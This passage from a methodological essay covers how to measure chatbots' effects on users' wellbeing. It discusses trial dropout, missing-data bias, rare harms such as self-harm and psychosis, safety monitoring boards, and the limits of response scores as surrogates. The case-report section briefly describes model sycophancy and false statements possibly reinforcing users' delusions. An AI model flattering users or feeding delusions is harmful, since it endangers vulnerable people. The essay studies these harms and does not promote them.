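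*Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms*, a 2020 review by Torous and colleagues, also found higher dropout rates. So did a 2020 review by Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz, whose figures appear in *Participant and trial characteristics reported in predictive analyses of trial attrition*.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Missing at the end of treatment or in the short term | Missing in the longer term |
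|---|---|---|---|
| Torous and colleagues (2020) | 18 | 26.2% | |
| Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz (2020) | 70 | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (2024) | 41 | 18.1% | 26.6% |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 79 | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Kraiss and colleagues (2026) | 169 | 28.0% with an app, 23.7% in comparison groups | |

The averages are a poor guide to any single trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that a new trial could lose between 3% and 84% of its participants by later follow-up. Torous and colleagues found that larger trials lost a larger share of their participants. Correcting for unpublished trials raised their dropout estimate from 26.2% to 47.8%, though the correction is a guess based on the pattern of published results. Still, a developer planning a large trial with little human contact can probably expect higher dropout than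 average.

In Liu and colleagues' analysis, people given an app were 49% more likely to drop out than people waiting for one, though the difference varied enormously between trials. *Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* suggests that waitlisted participants may stay because the trial is their way to get the app. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in dropout between apps and active controls or placebo apps, so a trial comparing two versions of a chatbot may have less trouble with unequal dropout than a waitlist trial.

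Non-use is harder to summarize. In the trials that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 92% of participants opened the app at least once, and 62% did the minimum the researchers had asked for. But according to Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), only a quarter of the trials reported the second figure, and researchers with poor results may have been the least willing to report it.

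People give up apps much faster outside trials. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) tracked 93 popular Android apps. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. These figures somewhat overstate non-use, because a person who opens an app once a week doesn't open it on most days. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared usage of the same programs inside and outside trials. The median program got about four times as much use from trial participants, whom researchers had recruited and assessed before and after, as it did from the public.

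### What payment buys and what it costs

Trials that pay people to talk to AI models have kept most of their participants. About 95% answered the second survey in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, and 89% completed Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warmer models. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' three-week trial (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026), 84.3% of the people assigned a chatbot completed all 12 conversations.

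Those who did so earned a $10 bonus on top of their hourly pay, so the trial can't show how many would have left without it. Its estimates may be too large for a product that most people would abandon, and too small for one that some people would use for hours a day.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by paying people to answer questions whether or not they use the product, though payment alone may not be enough. Torous and colleagues found no difference in dropout between trials that paid participants for assessments and trials that didn't, but researchers may have been more likely to pay when they expected high dropout. Liu and colleagues found that reminders and human contact were associated with lower dropout. Any reminders should be about the survey, because reminding people to use the product would make the trial less realistic.

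### A year of Character.AI users

Long studies can lose most of their participants even when researchers pay them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them (37.1%) answered a second survey, although it offered $10 and the first had paid $4.

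The losses were probably due mainly to participants becoming inactive on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them, rather than to the chatbot. By the second survey, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. The researchers had followed Prolific's rules and collected no identifying information, so they had no other way to contact these people. Over 90% of the roughly 480 participants they could still reach answered the survey.

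People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, with 37% lower odds for each standard deviation of intensity. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return, with 27% lower odds per standard deviation. The second survey therefore underrepresents heavy users, who may be most at risk.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and uses it to correct the results. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to how they are doing. The number of Prolific tasks a person had previously completed is a reasonable candidate, because experienced participants were much more likely to return. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't remove bias from causes they did not record. For example, the first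 survey would not show that someone later stopped answering because of a breakup.

Among people who returned for the second survey, those who reported more intensive chatbot use in it had slightly lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to less time with other people. This is weak evidence of causation because the researchers did not randomize anything and measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in that same survey.

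### When missing answers cause bias

Data are *missing at random* if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of a missing answer doesn't depend on what that answer would have been. Despite the name, dropout can follow a strong pattern and still meet this condition. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial in which people who dropped out by the first follow-up had averaged 9.2 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at the start, compared with 7.3 for those who stayed. The researchers knew everyone's starting score, so they could compare people who started with the same score. If dropout depended on nothing else, this would remove the bias it causes.

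Data are *missing not at random* if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an answer is missing still depends on what it would have been. Suppose two people have identical records, including a starting score of 9 points. One improves and answers the final survey, while the other gets worse and can't face it. Researchers can't use the recorded data to check whether this happened, because they would need the missing answers.

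Dropout can bias a trial even when it is equal in both arms. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people get a new model and 1,000 keep the old one. In each arm, 400 people improve and 150 drop out. With the new model, most of those who drop out are doing badly and find it unsympathetic, so only 30 of the 150 have improved. With the old model, most of those who drop out feel better and lose interest in the study, so 90 of the 150 have improved. Among the people who remain, 370 of 850 (43.5%) have improved with the new model and 310 of 850 (36.5%) with the old one. The new model appears to raise the improvement rate by 7 percentage points, although the same number of people improved in each arm.

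Similar dropout rates in the two arms can also conceal differences between those who leave and those who stay. In an 18-month trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology"*, 41.7% of the app group and 37.5% of the comparison group dropped out, not a significant difference. But dropouts differed in age, cognitive decline and caregiver burden from the people who stayed. Researchers should therefore compare who left each arm as well as how many, though they can compare only the characteristics they recorded.

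### How much the missing people could change the result

Researchers can calculate how far the missing answers could change a result without assuming anything about why people left. Suppose 1,000 people get a new model and 1,000 keep the old one. In the new arm, 850 answer the final survey and 340 of them have improved. In the old arm, 900 answer and 315 have improved.

| What happened to the missing people | Improved, new model | Improved, old model | Difference |
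|---|---|---|---|
| They improved as often as others in their arm | 40.0% | 35.0% | +5.0 points |
| None of them improved | 34.0% | 31.5% | +2.5 points |
| Worst case: none of the 150 in the new arm improved, all 100 in the old arm did | 34.0% | 41.5% | −7.5 points |
| Best case: all 150 in the new arm improved, none of the 100 in the old arm did | 49.0% | 31.5% | +17.5 points |

Among the people who answered, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points, so a developer could report a significant benefit. That interval covers only chance variation. Depending on how the missing people would have answered, the true difference among these 2,000 people could be anywhere from −7.5 to +17.5 points. This range is 25 points wide because 15% of one arm and 10% of the other are missing, and it would be just as wide with a million people per arm and the same percentages missing.

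The extreme cases are very unlikely. If the 100 missing people in the old arm improved at the same 35% rate as those who answered, that arm would have 350 improvements. The benefit would then disappear if only 10 of the 150 missing people in the new arm (7%) had improved, compared with 40% of those who answered. Losing mainly the people who disliked the new model might produce some gap, but one this large would be surprising. A benefit smaller than 5 points is more plausible. If the missing people in the new arm improved half as often as those who answered, the benefit would be 2 points.

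### What each analysis assumes

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned arm. It measures the effect of offering the product, without assuming anything about why people stopped using it. The analysis needs everyone's outcome, so when some are missing, researchers have to choose a way to account for them, which the term "intention-to-treat" doesn't specify. Kraiss and colleagues found that 67% of app trials reported an intention-to-treat analysis, but judged only 47% to be at low risk of bias from dropout.

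One traditional way to handle missing outcomes is to assume that nobody who left improved. Researchers often consider this cautious, and in the worked example it halves the estimated benefit. It would exaggerate the benefit if more people had left the old arm than the new one.

A completer analysis uses only the people who finished. If "finished" means answering the last survey, the analysis assumes that people who left each arm would have done about as well as those who stayed in it. If it means using the product as intended, the analysis is called a per-protocol analysis. This leaves out people who did answer the survey, so the groups being compared are no longer the ones that were randomly assigned.

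With multiple imputation, researchers fill in each missing answer with a plausible value, predicted from what they know about the person, such as starting scores and earlier surveys, plus some random variation. They repeat this perhaps 20 times, analyze each completed dataset, and average the results. The spread among the results indicates how much uncertainty the missing answers add. In its standard form, this method assumes that data are missing at random and that the prediction model is right. Ibrahim and colleagues used full-information maximum likelihood, which makes the same basic assumption but estimates the effect without filling in individual answers.

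Sometimes a developer wants to know how a feature affects those who would use it if offered. This is the complier average causal effect. Let π be the share of people who would use the feature. If the offer does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is π times the effect on users, so

$$\text{effect on those who would use it} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\pi}$$

Researchers can't tell who in the comparison arm would have used the feature, but because assignment is random, they can expect the same share as in the other arm.

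*Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* (Hesser, 2020) applied the method to a trial of 309 people with irritable bowel syndrome. Both arms received an online treatment, but only one included exposure therapy, in which patients face the symptoms and situations they fear. In that arm, 55% of participants reached the exposure module. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.42 SD, so the effect on those who would reach the module was about 0.42/0.55 = 0.76 SD. A per-protocol analysis, which excluded people who had not reached the module, gave 0.58 SD.

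The formula requires that nobody in the comparison arm can get the feature and that being offered it without using it has no effect. Hesser notes that the second condition fails if people who don't take up a treatment feel demoralized by the missed opportunity. A strict definition of use can also inflate the estimate. *Effectiveness of an unguided modular online intervention for highly anxious parents* used three definitions of compliers: people who began two modules, completed at least two, or completed all eight. Suppose the intention-to-treat effect is 0.10 SD and these definitions cover 60%, 40% and 10% of people. The formula then gives effects of 0.17, 0.25 and 1.0 SD. The last figure is absurd because it credits the whole benefit to people who finished all eight modules and none to those who finished seven.

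Complier-effect analysis suits optional features. *Engagement With a Remote Symptom-Tracking Platform Among Participants With Major Depressive Disorder* used it for a progress page, and counted anyone who viewed the page at least once in 12 weeks as a complier. Few trials use it. *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* (Elkes, Cro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 articles and found 19 that adjusted an effect for usage. Two of those estimated complier effects, and the other 17 used per-protocol analyses.

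Eysenbach proposed another way to study committed users. Researchers wait until the people who are going to quit have done so, then take the product away from a randomly chosen half of those who remain. This works only if the benefits stop when people stop using the product, and the benefits of Mindsurf, the app in the Mexican trial, apparently continued after people stopped using it.

### When an update drives users away

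The complier formula rarely applies to a new default model, because the model is not an optional feature. The update still affects users who dislike the new model and move to a competitor. The intention-to-treat effect is usually the one that matters for a model update, and estimating it requires outcomes from people who have left.

Surveying only the remaining users can make a harmful update look helpful. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 users, of whom 300 are lonely and score 50 on a loneliness scale, while the other 700 score 35. The average is 39.5. The new arm gets a safer model that flatters people less, and half of its lonely users leave. If nobody's loneliness changes, the 850 who remain will average 37.6, and a survey inside the app will show an improvement of almost 2 points. If the 150 who left turn to a more flattering chatbot and become 4 points lonelier, the true average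 in the new arm will rise to 40.1, but the survey will show the same improvement.

If users leave because they feel better, a survey of those who remain will instead understate the benefit. Few women were still opening Mindsurf at six months, so a survey inside the app would have missed most of the people the app had helped.

Researchers can include people who leave by contacting them outside the product. Zhang and colleagues ran the second Character.AI survey through Prolific, so they could include people who had stopped using chatbots, who made up 108 of the 439 respondents. A developer could also ask participants for an email address and phone number at the start, then send everyone the same questions on the same dates. In the trial with cognitively impaired patients, researchers conducted 117 of the 650 final follow-ups by telephone. If the researchers in the worked example reached 100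 of the 150 people missing from the new arm and 75 of the 100 missing from the old one, the range of possible results would shrink from 25 points to 7.5.

Recruiting survey participants before assigning them to a model also helps. People who decline at that stage limit whom the results apply to, but they can't make the two arms different. If a developer assigns a million users first and surveys them afterwards, and 10% of each arm responds, the worst-case and best-case estimates of the effect will be 180 points apart. In a trial with 2,000 people who had agreed to answer, 90% of whom did, the estimates would be 20 points apart.

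## Rare and severe harms

Trials are worst at measuring harms such as suicide, self-harm and psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), which prompt many of the safety changes developers make. Few of these cases occur even in a large trial, and researchers have good reasons to exclude the people most at risk. Someone who dies or is hospitalized during a trial also can't answer its final questionnaire.

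### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 0.10% of people with the old model harm themselves during a trial, and a new model would reduce that to 0.08%. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each arm is

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 standard errors behind Lehr's formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, a trial needs about 352,000 people per arm. It would then expect about 352 cases of self-harm with the old model and 282 with the new one. The difference of 70 is only 2.8 times its standard error of 25, despite the enormous sample, because the precision depends mainly on the number of cases.

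This trial would need 705,000 participants, and no published trial of a chatbot's behavior comes close to that size. The 169 app trials that Kraiss and colleagues analyzed had only about 6% as many participants in total.

A large developer could easily find that many users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and if the rate of self-harm among 900 million people fell from 0.10% to 0.08%, 180,000 fewer people would harm themselves. Finding out what happened to the people in the trial would be harder. A developer can see what users type but not whether they later went to an emergency room, and a survey would miss those who died.

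A small trial in which nobody is harmed is also weak evidence that a harm is rare. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no cases among 1,000 people, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 2.7 million people out of 900 million. For a group of 106, the size of Therabot's, the limit is 2.8%. To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 users, a developer would need to follow about 300,000 people without seeing a case.

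### An online course that may have increased self-harm

In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), Simon, Shortreed and colleagues tested two programs for preventing self-harm among 18,882 outpatients at four American health systems. All the patients had reported on the PHQ-9 that they thought about death or self-harm on more than half the days in the past two weeks.

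The researchers found these patients through their medical records and randomized them automatically to three arms. They left the first arm in usual care and never contacted those patients. They offered the second arm care management, in which staff regularly assessed patients' risk and helped them get follow-up care. They offered the third an online course in four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), including mindfulness and paced breathing, with encouraging messages from a coach. Full DBT, which involves individual and group sessions, had reduced repeated self-harm in trials with volunteers, so it seemed sensible to try a short version that could reach thousands of people.

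Over 18 months, 540 patients harmed themselves, and 45 of them died. The percentages in the table come from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

| Arm | Patients who harmed themselves | Estimated share over 18 months | Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 162 | 3.1% | |
| Care management | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
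| Online skills course | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two arms, so 1.29 means patients offered the course harmed themselves at a 29% higher rate. That is roughly one extra case per 125 people offered it. The interval runs from 2% to 64% higher, so the true increase could be very small.

The records could also be biased. Patients in touch with a program may be more willing to seek care after harming themselves, so the researchers did an analysis that counted only self-harm leading to hospitalization or death. The hazard ratio was similar (1.34). These patients may also be more willing to admit that an injury was deliberate, so another analysis added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm. The ratio fell to 1.17. Neither result was statistically significant. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based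 outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, said that the course "may have" increased risk, which seems about right. The trial is stronger evidence that the course didn't help much than that it increased risk, since even the most favorable end of the interval is a slight increase in self-harm.

Only 39% of the patients offered the course ever engaged with it, and 12% still did after three months. In both programs, self-harm was most common among patients who started but left within three months, and least common among those who declined. The researchers suggested that such limited help disappointed some patients and left them more discouraged, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. That may be right, but the researchers did not randomize who left early. Simon also blames the team's lack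 of real-time feedback on how patients were reacting to its messages.

Simon and colleagues wrote that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022). Simon and Shortreed asked whether they had skipped a step by going straight from intensive therapy for a few hundred motivated volunteers to a light version for thousands of people who had not asked for it.

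Developers take a similar step when they teach a chatbot to suggest a breathing exercise to everyone who seems to be in distress. A chatbot sees how the user replies and can adjust its response, so the result doesn't directly apply to chatbots. But clinicians grading the course's content would probably have approved of it. An ordinary trial would also have missed the problem, because with 1,000 people per arm, the same rates would give about 31 cases with usual care and 39 with the course, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

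### Helping people use a helpline

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a safety feature on a live platform, with an outcome that is much easier to measure. Their paper, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied Koko, an anonymous app that Morris co-founded, where users help each other with stressful situations. The app randomized 39,450 new users when they opened their accounts. Over about six weeks, its classifiers and human moderators flagged posts by 1,580 of them as signs of a possible crisis.

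All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked those in the treatment arm how likely they were to use one. If they said they were unlikely to, the app showed them a menu of common worries with a short response to each. For example, users who feared that a helpline would call the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

The outcome was whether users said, typically about 11 hours later, that they had tried any of the services. In the treatment arm, 48.9% said they had, compared with 39.8% in the control arm. The trial did not measure self-harm or whether users felt better after contacting a service. It is good evidence that a short message can change how people in crisis react, but it can't show that fewer of them came to harm.

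Even the evidence about reactions is incomplete, because only 652 of the 1,580 users answered the follow-up. If everyone else is counted as not having used a service, the rates of use are 20.5% in the treatment arm and 16.1% in the control arm. That still favors the message, but it assumes that nobody who didn't answer used a service. If the missing users in the control arm instead used services as often as those who answered, the benefit would disappear at a rate of 33% among the missing users in the treatment arm, compared with 49% among the treatment users who answered. Users at high risk were also slightly less likely to answer, although that difference could be due to chance.

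Developers could still use the trial's method of randomization to test a new crisis response, by assigning accounts in advance and changing only what happens after a detector identifies danger. The trial's two arms had the same experience until a post was flagged, so the feature couldn't have influenced who was flagged.

### Pooling small trials

Combining several trials can reveal a harm that each is too small to reveal on its own. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combined 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* reports that suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The agency ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent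 kind.

The average trial had about 183 patients. If half of them took the drug, the expected number of cases would be between three and four on the drug and about two on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With all the trials combined, the expected numbers are about 88 and 44, and the difference is almost four times its standard error.

The FDA had to define the cases before adding them up, because drug companies had labeled similar events differently. One trial recorded events suggesting suicidality as "emotional lability", while a patient's slap to her own face was counted as a suicide attempt. The FDA commissioned researchers at Columbia University to write common definitions that separated suicide attempts from preparations, suicidal thoughts and self-injury without intent to die. Nine experts then classified 427 events without knowing which patients had taken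 a drug.

The experts also read reports of accidents and other serious events, and found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had classified as something else. But they counted only 34 suicide attempts, while the companies had counted 78. In 2010 the FDA recommended that all trials with psychiatric patients use an assessment that fits these definitions, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*.

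The trials mostly recorded suicidal events when patients happened to mention them, so better labels couldn't correct for events that nobody had asked about. Patients on a drug may have had more side effects, and so more conversations with doctors in which such events could come up. On questionnaires that asked everyone about suicidal thoughts, the drug groups did no worse. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 paper that defends the warning, acknowledges that three later trials with systematic questions found similar rates on drug and placebo. The antidepressants also had benefits to weigh against the risk. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* reports a later analysis of 27 trials, in which 61% of young people with depression responded to a drug and 50% to placebo.

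Pooling trials can also be reassuring. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* combined records from 3,805 participants in trials of online therapy without a therapist. Symptoms clearly worsened in 5.8% of those who got the therapy and 9.1% of controls. This is good evidence that the programs don't commonly make people worse, but it is weaker evidence about suicide attempts, which are much rarer than worsening symptoms.

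Researchers could do the same for chatbots. By the formula above, 24 trials with 1,000 people per arm could together detect a doubling of self-harm from 0.10% to 0.20%, if they compared similar models and defined self-harm in the same way. But researchers would have to publish their counts, including zeros, and many who study apps don't. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events at all.

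Some of the published counts are also hard to use. In *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, and they did so by counting the participants who left, which omits anyone who was harmed but stayed. In the trial reported in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, only 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group provided follow-up data on adverse events, so similar rates of harm among those who answered are weak evidence about the rest.

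### Leaving out the people most at risk

Researchers testing a chatbot have good reasons to turn away people who are suicidal or psychotic. One arm may get a model that the researchers suspect is worse, and someone who is psychotic may be unable to give meaningful consent. A team that recruits anonymous participants online may also have no way to send help. Drug researchers have faced the same problem, and the antidepressant trials generally did not include patients who were suicidal at the time, according to Psychiatric Times.

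Even a trial that admits everyone will include few users at risk of severe harm unless it is very large. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts in a given week, a trial with 2,000 ordinary users would include about three who do.

A small group can account for much of the harm. Suppose 1% of users are at high risk, and 5% of that group will harm themselves during a trial, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. A million users would then include 500 cases among the 10,000 at high risk and 495 among the other 990,000. If an update prevents a fifth of the high-risk cases and none of the others, a trial that excludes high-risk users will find no benefit, no matter how many people it enrolls. A trial of all users would need about 1.5 million people per arm to detect the benefit, while a trial of only high-risk users would need about 6,700 per arm.

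Simon and colleagues could include people at high risk because every patient kept their usual care and the programs were added to it. On Koko, everyone who might be in crisis got the list of services. A developer could keep its existing crisis safeguards in both arms and randomize only a new feature. Ideally, it would work with a health system whose clinicians can respond in an emergency and whose records show who was hospitalized. The result would then apply only to what the feature adds to those safeguards, as with the safety filter in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

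### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

A trial with people at high risk also needs someone to check the results as they come in, usually a data and safety monitoring board. The board is a group of independent experts who can see how each arm is doing and recommend stopping the trial. A stopping rule, set in advance, defines how large a difference between arms should prompt that recommendation.

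Rare events make it hard to choose a good rule for pausing a trial. If two equally large arms have the same risk, each new case is equally likely to come from either one. Suppose a board will pause the trial if at least nine of the first ten cases come from the new model's arm. This will happen about 1% of the time if the models are equally safe, but only about 10% of the time if the new model doubles the risk. Lowering the threshold to eight cases would raise the chance of catching the doubled risk to 30%, with a false alarm about 5% of the time. Because a paused trial can resume but deaths are irreversible, boards can reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than researchers would accept about benefits.

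The board for Simon and colleagues' trial met three times a year, but it had little data early on, partly because records of suicide deaths arrived late. An ethics committee had also ruled that interim checks couldn't include the outcomes of patients who actively refused a program. These patients turned out to have the lowest risk. The checks excluded them from the program arms but included everyone in the usual-care arm, which made the programs look more dangerous than they were.

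At the board's last review, this incomplete comparison produced a warning of increased risk. After programmers added the missing patients, the difference fell below the threshold, and the board recommended continuing the trial. The final analysis nevertheless found more self-harm among patients offered the course. Simon and Shortreed concluded that interim checks should include everyone randomized, for the same reason that the final analysis does. They also recommended paying for at least two statisticians and letting researchers talk to the board, which their own team could not do directly.

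### Case reports

Most of the direct evidence on chatbots and psychosis consists of case reports and conceptual papers, according to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe emerging reports of delusional thinking in people who used chatbots intensively. They propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a model's sycophancy and false statements.

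Case reports can reveal a harm that no trial was designed to detect, and show how it develops. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If these harms usually develop that slowly, a trial with one 20-minute conversation would miss them however many people it enrolled.

Case reports can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, then 225,000 of 900 million chatbot users would develop it even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them will discuss their delusions with a chatbot, and a few of those conversations will reach a psychiatrist or a newspaper. A transcript in which the model adds new details to a delusion is more convincing evidence than timing alone, but the person might have become ill anyway. The National Academy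 of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that panelists agreed that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

*Digital Adverse Events* recommends classifying harms associated with AI in a structured way, without assuming that the AI caused them. Such records would be more useful if developers also assigned users to models at random. Suppose a developer gives two models to equally large random groups for a year and receives 60 reports of serious harm from the first group and 30 from the second. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If users in both groups were equally likely to report a harm they had experienced, the developer would have strong evidence that the first group's model was more dangerous, even without knowing which of the 60 people would have been harmed anyway.

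## When a response score can stand in for a user outcome

A developer that updates its model every few months can't wait for a six-month trial each time. It would rather score the new model's replies and infer from the score whether users will be better off. A score used this way is a surrogate, a quicker or cheaper measure that replaces the user outcome. Cancer researchers use a surrogate when they judge a drug by whether tumors shrink rather than by how long patients live. OpenAI's compliance scores are surrogates when someone interprets a rise in them as a benefit to users.

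### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. According to *Informed decision-making*, a review of such methods, Prentice wanted any test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. The main requirement is that once we know someone's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their outcome. Let *S* be the score of the replies a user gets, *Y* the user's outcome and *W* the model they have, old or new. Then

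$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

or, in a common shorthand, *Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*. Take all the users whose replies score 80 out of 100. If the condition holds, those with the new model will be just as lonely a month later, on average, as those with the old one. Any effect of the update on loneliness has to show up in the score.

A correlation between the score and well-being is a much weaker property, as an invented example shows.

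| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get high-scoring replies | 50% of users, average well-being 60 | 80% of users, average well-being 56 |
| Users who get low-scoring replies | 50% of users, average well-being 50 | 20% of users, average well-being 46 |
| Everyone | 55 | 54 |

With either model, users who get high-scoring replies average 10 points higher on well-being than other users. The new model gives such replies to another 30% of users, yet average well-being falls by 1 point. A developer relying on the correlation would have predicted a 3-point gain.

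Prentice's condition fails here because users with the same score are 4 points worse off with the new model. Perhaps its replies are so pleasant that people stay up late reading them, and the score measures the quality of a reply but not how much the reader sleeps.

A score can also mislead without any such side effect. Suppose the replies don't affect well-being, but people who are doing well write clearer messages and therefore get better replies. Improving the replies to everyone else would raise the score without changing their well-being.

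Statisticians call the harmful case the surrogate paradox. It can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. For a chatbot they would be:

- Whichever model users have, those with higher scores are better off.
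- The new model doesn't reduce the share of users above any given score. This is stricter than raising the average. An update that slightly improves ordinary replies but ruins a few replies to people in crisis would fail.
- Among users with the same score, those with the new model are at least as well off as those with the old one.

Checking the last condition requires a trial that measures both the score and the outcome, and that trial would already show whether the update helped. This is probably one reason *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice.

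### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

The standard warning about surrogates comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those heartbeats with drugs seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients who did well on the surrogate, meaning that the drugs could suppress their extra heartbeats, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

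The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Journal Watch (1991) reports the same totals. The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients, and most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped using both drugs early and could not explain the deaths. Nonlethal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both arms, so watching for them would not have warned doctors either.

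A second trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers also ended that trial early, after too many patients on the drug died of heart problems in the first two weeks.

Researchers measured the irregular heartbeats accurately, and the drugs did suppress them. A developer with more accurate graders can therefore still make the same mistake of treating a better score as proof of a better outcome for users.

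### Good responses that did not help users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models on medical scenarios, then tested how well people handled the same scenarios with a model's help. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms, name the conditions that might explain them, and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three arms each got one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control arm could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

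Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control arm at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

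In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. An offline test that gives a model the whole case and grades its answer doesn't measure how well users describe their symptoms or choose among the model's suggestions.

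Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than real people did. Developers who now test their models with simulated conversations therefore have reason for caution, although their simulations may be better than the one in this study.

The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users haven't mentioned. Because the study compared only three models, it is stronger evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee a benefit than that a *rise* in the score is uninformative. Llama 3 did best on its own (99.2%) and Command R+ did worst (90.8%), but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with participants, a reversal that could easily be due to chance.

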